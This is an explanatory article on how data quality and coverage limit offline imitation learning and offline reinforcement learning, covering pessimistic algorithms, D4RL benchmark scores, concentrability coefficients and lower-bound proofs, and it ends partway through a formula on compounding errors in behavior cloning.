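# How data quality and coverage limit offline imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning

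## Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline learning trains a decision-making agent only on recorded data. For example, a program might learn to choose treatments from the histories of past patients, or to move a robot arm from logs of its earlier movements. The program can go over the data any number of times, but it cannot try anything out until it is put to use. There are two families of methods: imitation learning, which copies the recorded behavior, and offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), which uses recorded rewards to look for behavior better than any in the data.

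Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason for accepting the limits of a fixed dataset. In clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, the patients, users and students are part of the system that the agent acts on. Nobody can simulate them accurately, and an untrained agent's experiments could harm them, whereas logging what doctors or teachers already do affects no one. But the agent then depends heavily on the dataset, which Jiang and Xie treat as the first thing to consider.

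### States, policies and values

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, a description of the situation, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. It takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a new state s′, which depends only on s, a and perhaps chance. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. One pass through the task is a run, the number of steps in it is the horizon, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many authors multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

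The aim is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. The person or system that produced the recordings also followed a policy, or a mixture of several, which researchers call the behavior policy. Examples include a doctor's habits and a half-trained robot controller.

A value function estimates the return to expect from a state, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state, written Q(s, a). For the best possible policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

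Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over possible next states if the outcome is random. Q-learning estimates this value by repeatedly updating on recorded steps (s, a, r, s′). For each step, it adds r to the discounted value of the best action in s′, using its current estimates, and moves Q(s, a) toward the result. Over many updates, a reward at the end of a run raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. In a small problem, the estimates are stored in a table. In a large one, a neural network produces them, and it will output a value for any action, whether or not the dataset contains that action. This causes most of the difficulties described below.

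### Four ways to learn from recordings

The simplest method is behavior cloning (BC), which uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from each recorded state. BC needs no rewards, but it cannot distinguish good recorded actions from bad ones, so it needs many recordings of a competent demonstrator.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same recordings but infers a reward function from them, usually to train a policy on it. The reward can be very crude, such as 1 for every step of the expert's recordings and 0 for every other step, or a classifier's score of how closely a state resembles the expert's. Having a reward also lets the agent learn from recordings that are not worth copying in full.

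Sometimes the expert's actions are missing. A video of a person opening a drawer shows a sequence of states but none of the motor commands a robot would need. Learning from such data is called imitation learning from observation. In *Value from Observations*, Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025) give the agent an expert dataset of state sequences without actions and a background dataset of unspecified quality that includes actions. The background data link actions to their effects.

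Background data can help in two common ways when the expert's recordings lack actions. A researcher can train a model on the background data to guess which action led from one state to the next, use it to label the expert's recordings, and then clone the expert. Bloesch and colleagues instead learn a state value V from both datasets, which is possible because V takes only states as input, and then clone the background actions, giving more weight to those that lead to higher-value states. Because this last step uses only background actions, there is nothing useful to weight if none of them leads toward the states the expert visited.

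Offline RL needs the most recorded information (states, actions and rewards), but it does not assume that the recorded behavior is good. It aims to learn the best policy that the data can support, which may be much better than the behavior policy.

### Why ordinary value learning fails offline

Q-learning often fails badly when trained only on recorded data, even though its update does not depend on which policy chose the recorded actions. The failure comes from the maximum in the Bellman equation, which is taken over all actions in the next state, including ones the dataset never shows there. The network has to extrapolate values for those actions. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high. The inflated value then becomes the training target for the previous step, so the error spreads backward through the value function and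 the policy shifts toward the actions with the most exaggerated estimates.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. An online agent lowers its estimate of an overrated action when it tries the action and gets a poor result, but an offline agent can't run new trials to correct the estimate.

The experiments used a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper and DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns a Q function and a policy together. The first dataset held everything an agent recorded over a million training steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, which should give broad coverage. The second came from a fully trained expert. The third test was the most informative. Two agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them chose the actions. The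 other agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates fluctuated widely or diverged. The agent trained on the expert's data soon began to prefer actions the expert had never taken, and it learned nothing useful.

More data of the same kind does not help much. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues, reproduces an experiment in which an offline agent's return first rises with training and then collapses. The collapse occurred even with a larger dataset, so overfitting does not explain it. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar weakness on Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on data from a single behavior policy could not match that policy.

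The failure depends on gaps in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes fitted Q-iteration, the simplest offline version of Q-learning, as working well when coverage is good and getting worse as the gaps grow. If the behavior policy picks every action equally often, the algorithm has no unseen actions whose values it could overestimate.

### Two forms of pessimism

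The remedies all rely on distrusting whatever the data do not cover, an approach researchers call pessimism or conservatism. One form constrains the policy. BCQ, an algorithm by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a separate model to propose actions resembling the recorded ones, then uses the value function to choose only among those proposals, with small adjustments allowed.

The effect of requiring the new policy to resemble the behavior policy depends on how resemblance is defined. If the behavior policy was uniformly random, a rule that keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones would force the new policy to stay nearly random, even though the data are well suited to finding a better policy. Levine and colleagues therefore argue that the constraint should rule out actions missing from the data but let the policy settle on one action among those present.

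The other form penalizes values. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of the actions with the highest current estimates and raises the values of recorded actions. The ordinary Bellman update limits how far the values of recorded actions move, so the penalty mainly lowers the values of other actions. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) describes Implicit Q-learning (IQL) as avoiding the problem by never maximizing over unseen actions.

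Too much pessimism can keep an offline reinforcement learning method from improving on the most common behavior in its data, and too little can keep it from learning the task. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) reports an experiment with mixed recordings of two agents crossing a small grid. An agent that took the shortest path, of 13 steps, supplied 20% of the data, and one that took a safer path of 17 steps supplied the other 80%. With a heavy penalty, conservative Q-learning (CQL) learned the 17-step path, as behavior cloning (BC) did. With a light penalty it found the 13-step path, and with a still lighter one it failed to learn the task. Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that too much pessimism was among the bigger obstacles to better scores on the benchmarks of the time.

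### Quality and coverage

Data quality is how high the returns of the recorded runs are. Coverage is how much of the relevant range of states and actions the dataset contains. One can increase while the other decreases, though people often conflate them when they speak of good data.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* describes an experiment in which an expert in an empty six-by-six grid chose a random action with some probability. With no randomness, 1,000 runs had an average return of 0.991 and an average length of 6 steps. With only random actions, the average return fell to 0.796 and the average length rose to 113 steps, but the runs covered the whole grid and included the available actions about equally often. BC did well only on the expert data. DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network and no pessimism, failed on the expert data and did well on the random data.

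Random data are not always good for offline RL. Random steps reach everywhere in a grid this small, but when the same researchers ran a random agent in a grid with lava, only 3.1% of its runs earned any reward. Random behavior covers many actions, but only in the states it reaches.

The usual sources of data differ on both counts.

| Kind of data | Where it comes from | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
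| Random | An untrained policy | Low | Many actions, but only in states that are easy to reach |
| Medium | A policy whose training stopped early | Middling | Fairly narrow, around one way of behaving |
| Expert | A fully trained policy or a skilled person | High | Narrowest |
| Noisy expert | An expert with some random actions mixed in | Falls as the noise grows | Widens as the noise grows |
| Mixed | Runs from policies of different quality | Depends on the proportions | Wider than any one part |
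| Replay | Everything an agent recorded while training online | From random up to the level reached | Wide |
| Self-collected | Earlier policies of the learning agent itself | Rises if the agent improves | The states that the agent actually gets into |

Bloesch and colleagues object that most tests of imitation from observation use bimodal datasets, which contain only very good and very bad runs, whereas an agent that collects its own data will see a gradual range of quality. The difference matters for imitation methods that learn to tell expert data from the rest, because a wide gap in quality makes that easy.

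### D4RL and its scores

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark released with simulators for testing the finished policies. Its best-known datasets come from three simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) still test on these robots, with six datasets for each. The six are data from a random policy, data from a medium policy, data from an expert policy, an even mixture of medium and expert data, the replay data of the medium policy, and the replay data of a complete training run. The medium policy reaches about a third of the expert's performance. The expert is an agent trained online with soft actor-critic (SAC), another ordinary value-learning algorithm. Other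 parts of D4RL cover mazes, a kitchen, a robot hand and driving, with some data from human demonstrators.

Raw returns are hard to compare between robots, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Scores are normalized so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. For HalfCheetah, the random return is −280 and the expert return is 12,135. CQL trained on the medium data had a return of 5,232, so its score is 100 × (5,232 + 280) / (12,135 + 280), or 44.4. BC scored 36.1 on the same data. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 100. SAC trained offline on these data scored −4.3, worse than the random policy.

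The same SAC runs show how much an algorithm without pessimism depends on coverage. On all three robots, offline SAC reached a higher return with random data than with medium data. On HalfCheetah, the returns were 3,502 with random data and −809 with medium data. The medium policy behaves better than the random one, but its data leave out so many actions that the agent trained on them did worse. A BC agent on HalfCheetah scored 2.1 with random data, which was worse than its score with medium data.

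### One gap from the algorithm, one from the data

A small example shows the two different ways an offline agent can fall short. The example has five places, A to E. Half of the recorded runs go from A to B to C and end with a reward of 2. The other half go from D to B to E and end with a reward of 10. No run goes from A to E, and the agent will have to start at A.

BC copies the recorded actions in each state. From A it goes to B, the only move in the data. At B, half the recorded moves go to C and half to E, so BC chooses each with probability 1/2, and its average return is (2 + 10) / 2 = 6.

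Offline RL uses values instead. At B, the move to C has value 2 and the move to E has value 10, so the value of B is 10. With no discounting, the move from A to B also has value 10, and the policy goes from A to B to E. Joining the first half of one run to the second half of another in this way is called stitching. It gives a return of 10, five times that of any recorded run from A. Both methods used the same data, so the gap between 6 and 10 comes from the algorithm.

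Pessimism is useful even here. Suppose there is also a path from B to a place F that no run ever took. A network might estimate its value at 15 with no basis in the data, and a policy learned by plain Q-learning would then choose the move to F. A policy constraint rules out that move, and a value penalty lowers the estimate, ideally below 10.

The proportions in the data also matter, but they can affect BC more than offline RL. If only one run in a hundred went to E, BC from A would average 2.08. Offline RL could still get 10 if the dataset is big enough to contain a fair number of such runs and the pessimism is not so strong that it treats a rare move as an unknown one.

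If all the runs to E are removed, the recordings are the same whether the reward at E is 10 or −10. Any algorithm must then produce the same policy in both cases, and none can learn that the reward is 10. This second gap comes from the data. Theorists express it through the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes a step and how often the dataset contains that step. Here the coefficient is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. For example, an agent might already know that places resembling E usually give high rewards.

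Datasets for real tasks don't come with their gaps labeled. One of D4RL's tasks asks a simulated four-legged robot to walk through a maze to a goal, using recordings of walks between other points. In a medium-sized maze, eight of the nine offline methods that Fu and colleagues compared scored 0, including BC, while CQL scored 61.2. All nine used the same data, so the choice of algorithm clearly made a large difference. In the large maze, with the same kind of recordings, CQL scored only 15.8, even though Fu and colleagues had checked that the recorded walks covered most of the maze.

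Steier calls coverage the binding constraint in offline RL. The strong version of this view is that coverage, not the algorithm, limits performance. Testing it requires working out how much of a given shortfall is due to the data and how much to the algorithm. The algorithm may be at fault, or the dataset may lack something that a plot of its coverage does not show.

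## What theory proves about coverage in offline RL

The strong claim about coverage is that every possible algorithm fails without enough of it. This requires a proof, because experiments can only show that the algorithms tested fail on a dataset. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes the two kinds of result theorists look for. An upper bound gives an amount of data with which a particular algorithm solves every problem that meets stated conditions. A lower bound gives an amount below which every algorithm fails on at least one of those problems. When the two amounts match up to constant factors, no algorithm can do substantially better under those conditions, and the algorithm that achieves the upper bound is called minimax optimal.

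### The concentrability coefficient in numbers

Most of these conditions put a limit on the concentrability coefficient, the ratio that was infinite in the example with places A to E. Theorists write it C*:

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d* is the distribution of state-action pairs the optimal policy visits, with later steps weighted less if the problem discounts them, and μ is the distribution of pairs in the data. Suppose the optimal policy visits some pair with probability 0.1 and the data contain that pair with probability 0.001. The ratio is 100, so C* is at least 100, however well the data cover everything else. C* is always at least 1, because if μ were larger than d* on every pair the optimal policy visits, the probabilities in μ would add up to more than 1.

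The arithmetic is easiest in a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. The optimal policy always takes the best arm, so C* is 1 divided by that arm's share of the data. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved that a simple pessimistic algorithm trained on N samples has an expected loss of order √(C*/N), where the loss is how far the learned policy's expected return falls short of the best policy's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a loss of 0.1 requires C*/0.01 samples, which is 10,000 if C* is 100 and 200 if C* is 2. Both datasets contain about 100 samples of the best arm, because on average one in every C* samples is of that arm.

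Earlier theory required a limit on the same ratio for every policy, including terrible ones, so the data had to cover every state and action that any policy could reach. Che gives the game of Go as a case where that means nearly every state and action. C* involves only the optimal policy. If the data cover some decent policy but miss the optimal one, the bandit guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues still holds relative to the decent policy, with that policy's own ratio in place of C*.

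The largest ratio, C*, can make a dataset look worse than it is. Suppose a problem has 100 states and 2 actions, and the data is spread evenly over the 200 pairs, so that each has probability 0.005. If the optimal policy spends half its time on one pair, C* is 100, even though learning about that pair doesn't require half the dataset. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a clipped version that caps the policy's visit probabilities at 1 divided by the number of states. Here the cap is 0.01, so the clipped ratio is 0.01/0.005, or 2. Many of the same guarantees hold with this smaller number.

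### From expert data to broad data

Before this work, theorists mostly treated expert data and data with full coverage separately. They applied imitation methods to expert data, with a loss that shrinks like 1/N for a dataset of size N, and ordinary offline RL to data with full coverage, with a loss that shrinks like 1/√N. Cutting the loss tenfold takes ten times the data at the faster rate and a hundred times the data at the slower one.

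Rashidinejad and colleagues put both kinds of data on one scale. At C* = 1, the data come from the optimal policy. As C* rises, the dataset can hold more steps that the optimal policy would never take. At the other end, if every state-action pair has a probability of at least 0.001 in the data, C* is at most 1,000. They then asked whether a single algorithm could do as well as possible at every value of C* without being told the value, which the owner of a dataset rarely knows.

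In a bandit problem, the algorithm that picks the arm with the highest average reward in the data can fail even when the data is nearly expert. Suppose the best arm always pays 0.5, and each of the other arms pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the other arms appears once in the data and happened to pay 1, its average is 1, so the algorithm picks it. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, however large the dataset, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies over 90% of the samples and the algorithm's expected reward is still almost 0.3 below the best arm's.

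Their remedy is the lower confidence bound, or LCB. For each arm the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the average, and the penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of samples of that arm:

penalty = √( log(2A/δ) / (2 × number of samples) )

A is the number of arms and δ is a small tolerated probability of error, set to 1/N. With ten arms and 1,000 samples, an arm that appears once has a penalty of about 2.2, so its lucky average of 1 becomes a score of −1.2. The best arm, with 900 samples, has a penalty of 0.07, so it wins with a score of 0.43. Both algorithms have the same data, but only the one with the penalty takes into account how many samples each arm has.

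For problems with many states and steps, the algorithm subtracts a penalty of this kind at each Bellman update. The table gives the resulting losses, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the horizon. S is the number of states.

| Problem | Range of C* | Loss of the LCB algorithm | Smallest loss any algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2 or more | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
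| Bandit | Below 2 | √(C*/N) | Shrinks exponentially with N |
| Several states, one step | Any | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | The same |
| Several steps | Within about 1/N of 1 | S/N | S/N |
| Several steps | Between that and 1.1 | √(S·C*/N) | At least √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N |
| Several steps | 1.1 or more | √(S·C*/N) | √(S·C*/N) |

The second row covers the case where LCB provably fails to adapt. When C* is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data, and choosing the most common arm gives a loss that shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset. LCB can imitate that rule if its penalty is very large, because the sample counts then determine its choice. With no penalty, it picks the arm with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues compared bandits with C* = 1.5 and C* = 6 and proved that no single penalty setting achieves the best rate on both. So in a bandit, it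 helps to know what kind of dataset one has before setting the penalty.

This problem disappears when there are at least two states and the agent acts once. Copying the most common action no longer works, because the wrong action can be the most common one in some states. With C* = 1.2, for example, copying loses at least 0.2 on some problems, however much data it gets. LCB does as well as any algorithm can across the whole range of C*, without being given C*. The S/N term in its loss comes from states where the right action is missing from the dataset. The other term shrinks to zero as C* approaches 1, leaving the fast rate known from imitation learning.

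For multi-step problems, the theory still has a gap in the middle of the coverage scale. Errors in the values of later states feed into earlier ones, so a high sample count no longer guarantees that the algorithm picks the right action. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that LCB is optimal in this range too, and checked this on a three-step example.

The dependence on the horizon has since improved. In the 2021 analysis, a loss of ε takes about S·C*/((1−γ)^5 ε²) recorded steps. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about S·C*/((1−γ)^3 ε²), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 10,000 times less data. The gain comes from two changes to the algorithm and its analysis, with no change in coverage. The penalty now depends on how much the value of the next state varies, and each update uses the whole dataset, where the older analysis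 used a fresh portion each time.

### When a needed action is missing

If the data never contain a pair that the optimal policy uses, C* is infinite. The example with places A to E showed why no algorithm can succeed in this case, because the recordings were the same whether the reward at E was 10 or −10. The same argument gives the size of the loss. Suppose action x appears in no recording and gives a reward of 1 in one environment and −1 in another, while a second action is common in the data and gives 0 in both.

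Any algorithm must then take x with the same probability p in both environments. It loses 1 − p where x pays 1 and p where x pays −1. These losses add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. This holds for any N, so more recordings of the same kind do not help.

In this example, pessimism gives up performance where coverage is missing to avoid loss where it is adequate. A pessimistic algorithm sets p to 0. If x is bad, the common action is optimal, so C* is finite and the algorithm loses nothing. If x is good, the data don't cover the optimal action, and the algorithm loses 1.

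When C* is finite but large, the dataset can still miss the best arm by chance. If each sample has a 1% chance of coming from the best arm, a dataset of 100 samples has a 37% chance of not including it. With 1,000 samples, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

An infinite C* can also be harmless if the optimal policy rarely needs the missing pair. If it needs the pair in one run out of a million, doing without it barely lowers the expected return. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that one can leave a set of rare pairs out of the ratio and add a term for their total probability. The two-environment argument also assumes no outside knowledge, and much of the later theory concerns when an agent can infer what x does from similar actions.

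### The price of choosing the behavior policy in advance

C* describes a dataset that already exists. Somebody who is about to collect data would like to know how good they can make it. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considered a collector who must settle on one logging policy, meaning the behavior policy used for recording, before learning anything about the environment. This resembles a hospital or a school, where the people responsible have to approve the plan first. They proved that even with the best such policy, the collector needs at least on the order of

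A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

runs to learn a policy within ε of the best, where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and H the horizon.

The proof uses a chain of, say, ten states with four actions in each. One action leads to the next state, and the other three lead to a dead end where the agent gets no reward for the rest of the run. Only the right action in the last state gives a reward, which is noisy and averages either slightly above or slightly below zero. Two chains that differ only in the sign of that average produce identical data until a run reaches the end of the chain.

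A logging policy that picks among four actions at random makes ten right choices in a row on average once in 4^10, or 1,048,576, runs. Telling a noisy average reward of 0.1 from one of −0.1 takes roughly 100 such runs, so the policy needs about 100 million runs in total. An agent that can change its behavior between runs can try the actions in the first state until one works, keep that one, and move on to the next state. It reaches the last state after at most 28 runs and can measure the rewards there with a few hundred more.

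The chain has little to learn, with only 11 states, counting the dead end, and 44 state-action pairs. Xiao and colleagues note that if a simulator could put the agent directly into any state, the data needed would grow only in proportion to the number of pairs, with modest factors for the horizon. The exponential data requirement comes entirely from having to reach the far states by following a fixed policy.

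In the worst case, no logging policy does better than choosing actions uniformly at random. Suppose a policy takes one action 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. If the rare actions are the right ones, a run gets through the chain once in 10 billion attempts on average.

The exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H because a chain can't be longer than the run or use more states than the problem has. If either is small, the amount of data needed is manageable. With four actions and three steps, there are only 64 combinations. Xiao and colleagues also proved that the exponential part of the data requirement under random logging is only slightly larger than in the lower bound. They proved this for a plain algorithm without pessimism, which estimates the transition probabilities by counting and plans as if they were exact. They expected no major advantage from pessimism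 in this worst case. In the chain, C* under random logging is about a million, so even a better algorithm would have very little useful data to learn from.

### Why a good starting policy does not help

In practice, people usually collect data with the policy they already have, which may be quite good, rather than with random actions. Xiao and colleagues proved that even if this logging policy is within 2ε of the best possible return, getting within ε still takes an exponential number of runs in the worst case.

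The chain example makes this result less surprising. Suppose the reward at the far end is worth only 2ε on average. A policy that goes straight to the dead end earns 0, which is within 2ε of the optimum. Its good score gives no information about the ten actions that lead to the reward, and the policy will almost never take all ten by chance.

This theorem covers the worst case for where the remaining improvement could be. If the improvement is only one unusual action away from what the policy already does, a little randomness during data collection will capture it. The theorem also assumes that the data come from one fixed policy that doesn't adapt to earlier runs. Replay data from an online agent violate that assumption because the agent changed its policy as it learned. Data from deliberate exploration violate it too.

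The bounds are even more pessimistic when the goal is the long-run average reward per step, with no horizon or discounting. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no finite dataset from a fixed logging policy is enough for this goal. This is because a reward in a state that is very hard to reach can matter forever when there is no horizon or discounting to make very distant rewards negligible.

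### Good coverage that is still too little

The bounds above mostly treat each state separately. A robot's joint angles can take infinitely many values, so a practical agent has to generalize from the states in its data, typically with a neural network. Theorists model this by giving the algorithm a function class, a set of candidate value functions to choose from.

Two requirements on the function class come up constantly. Realizability means the class contains the optimal value function Q*. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class, or in a second class that the algorithm may use for these results. Q-learning uses the results as its training targets, and if the class can't represent a target, the error remains however much data there is. Che points out that adding functions to a class never breaks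 realizability but can break completeness, because the Bellman updates of the new functions may fall outside the class.

Proofs had already shown that offline RL can fail even with good coverage and a good function class. As Che recounts, Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that learning can take (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of numerical features that describe states and actions and H is the number of steps in a run. That is 10 billion samples for 20 features and 10 steps, even if the data spread in every direction of the features and the class can represent the value of every policy. The number is so large because errors grow at every step from the end of a run back to its start. In 2022, Foster and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the data cover what every policy visits, with a coverage coefficient of at most 16, but the amount of data required still grows with the number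 of states.

Their counterexample depends on recorded steps that no policy could produce. Che compares these to recordings of a cleaning robot that somebody has put on a shelf it would never reach by itself. The algorithm cannot recognize such steps, and they corrupt its value estimates. Tkachuk and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under that strong form of coverage, the difficulty goes away if the dataset consists of complete runs of a real policy. Two datasets with equally good coverage coefficients can therefore differ in what anyone can learn from them.

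These results left open a case closer to practice, in which the data cover only the optimal policy and the function class is both realizable and Bellman complete. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that these conditions are also not enough. Their counterexample has a C* of at most 2 and a class of only four functions.

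It begins with a choice between two actions, u and v. One has a slightly higher average reward, 1/2 + Δ compared with 1/2. That action leads to a random state in a large group, B, and the other leads to a random state in group A. Each group leads to its own final state. After group B, an action z that is common in the data gives a reward of 1. After group A, z gives 0, and getting 1 requires choosing correctly between two other actions that never appear in the data. A wrong guess there can lower the reward by 2.

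With optimal play, every state in either group has a value of exactly 1, so the value function helps in choosing between u and v only through the tiny difference Δ. An algorithm can safely obtain that value only after reaching group B, so it has to work out which action leads there. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. Or it can look for a state that appears in one recorded step as the result of u or v and in another as the start of the move to a final state. If the groups are large, finding such a state takes about √S samples. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, either method needs about a million samples.

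Until then the algorithm can only guess, and guessing loses a little over 0.5 out of a best possible return of about 1.5. Confusing two actions whose values differ by 0.001 normally lowers the return by 0.001. Here the loss is hundreds of times larger, because the algorithm can't carry out the plan that makes the two actions nearly equal. Recording complete runs does not remove the problem in general, since Liu and colleagues built a longer version that remains hard with such data. No fixed amount of data is enough for every problem with constant C*, because Δ can be arbitrarily small and the number of states arbitrarily large.

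### Decisions that more pessimism does not fix

Liu and colleagues separate the difficulty of estimating the value function from that of choosing a policy when several value functions still fit the data. They show how much the choice of policy can matter with a small example that has two actions, x and y, and two remaining candidate value functions. Under the first, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. Under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51.

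A common form of pessimism picks the candidate whose best value is lowest, here the second, and acts as if it were true. It therefore takes y, and loses 1 if the first candidate is correct. A more cautious rule compares the worst case of each action, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, and takes x, which loses at most 0.02. Both rules use the same data and candidates, so the difference in their possible losses comes from the algorithm.

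No rule for choosing works on the counterexample with u and v without extra structure in the problem. One such structure is a clear gap between the best action and the next best in every state. Another is regularization, a penalty for moving away from a given reference policy, which makes the best policy change smoothly with the values. Combined with a way to estimate the values, either one gives a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

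Regularization can also reduce the data needed in problems with few enough states to list. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, proved that with a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty, the data needed to get within ε of the best policy grow like 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². "Best" here takes the penalty into account, so that policy may achieve less reward than the true optimum. The guarantee for their first algorithm, which has no pessimism, contains a factor of e^(ηH(H+1)), where H is the number of steps and a larger η means a weaker penalty. With η = 0.1 and H = 10, that factor is about 60,000. Adding pessimism removes it. The algorithm without pessimism may not actually need 60,000 times the data, since an upper bound can be loose.

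### Covering the route back

The usual idea of coverage also falls short when the goal is to maximize the long-run average reward. A good policy for this goal typically settles into a set of states and stays there. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) proved in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that even when the data cover those states, an algorithm can fall at least 0.5 short of the best average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, however large the dataset.

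The example has two states. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Both states have an action "stay", which always works, and an action "leave", which rarely does. Suppose "leave" succeeds once in 100 tries from the bad state and once in a million from the good state. The best policy chooses "stay" in the good state and "leave" in the bad state.

Now suppose the dataset has a million samples of each action in the good state and 100 of each in the bad state. About one time in seven, none of the samples shows a successful departure from either state. "Stay" and "leave" then look the same everywhere, and the algorithm has to guess. Choosing "leave" in both states would be nearly harmless, because the agent would slip out of the good state once in a million steps and be back after about 100. But if it chooses "leave" in the good state and "stay" in the bad one,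 it will slip eventually and never come back, and its average reward is 0. (Zurek and colleagues extend the argument to policies that mix actions at random by adding many copies of "stay" to the bad state.)

More data from the good state would not have prevented this, because a slip can be rare enough to be missing from a dataset of any size. The data lacked information about how to recover, which takes a limited number of samples to learn. Their algorithm needs samples of the best policy's action in every state, including states that policy only passes through. The number needed per state is roughly the square of the time the policy takes to return to its usual states, and apart from logarithmic factors it does not grow with the accuracy required. With a return time of 100 steps, that is on the order of 10,000 samples per state. They also proved that a number proportional to the return time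 can be too few.

### From the worst case to a particular dataset

The owner of a dataset usually cannot compute C*, because that requires knowing the optimal policy, which the owner is trying to find. The upper bounds therefore rarely support a prediction such as "this dataset will give a policy within 5% of the best". Pessimistic methods do offer a useful value estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm's estimate is, with high probability, no higher than the true value of the policy it produces. If the estimate is well above the behavior policy's return, the owner has reason to expect an improvement. A low estimate can mean either that the policy is poor or that there is too little data to tell.

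Even that guarantee depends on conditions real datasets seldom meet, such as a manageable number of states and recorded steps drawn independently. The constants can also be too large for practical use. In the 2021 algorithm for multi-step problems, the penalty contains a factor of 2,000 inside the square root, multiplied by a logarithm that will usually be 10 or more. A state-action pair would have to appear over 20,000 times in one portion of the data before its penalty dropped below the largest value any policy could have. Methods used in practice, such as CQL, use the same principle but tune the strength of the penalty by trial, and the original algorithm's guarantees do not automatically apply to them.

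Each lower bound proves that some bad problem exists, but not how common such problems are. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On*, Q-learning with no pessimism did well on random data from a six-by-six grid. For a problem with 36 states, long runs and only two actions, the formula from the chain would require 2^35 runs, about 34 billion. The grid is easier because the agent can undo a wrong step, whereas one wrong step in the chain ruins the run. Real tasks fall somewhere between the two.

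Published results may mislead in the other direction. Xiao and colleagues complained in 2021 that the encouraging results in offline RL almost always came from data recorded by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data, which they considered unrealistic, keep C* small and favor pessimistic algorithms. The complaint does not apply to all of the D4RL benchmark, which also has random and replay datasets, but a good score on noisy expert data is weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform on data from an ordinary, mediocre source.

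Proofs that use two environments do apply directly to a specific dataset. If an action is missing from the data, and nothing else the dataset's owner knows about the system establishes whether that action is good or disastrous, no algorithm can determine which it is. The owner has to get that information elsewhere or do without the action.

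## What theory proves about imitation and inverse RL

Imitation can fail even with recordings of an optimal expert, which have the best possible coverage by the usual measure, a C* of 1. A copy of the expert makes mistakes, and a mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where the recordings contain no action to copy.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is in states that the expert visits, and each step is worth up to 1. In the worst case, one mistake leaves the policy lost for the rest of the run. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the cost. To make its first mistake at step t, the policy must choose correctly t − 1 times and then choose wrongly, which has probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). It then loses that step and all later ones,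 H − t + 1 steps in total. The expected loss is

Hε + (H−1)·ε(1−ε) + (H−2)·ε(1−ε)² + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1)

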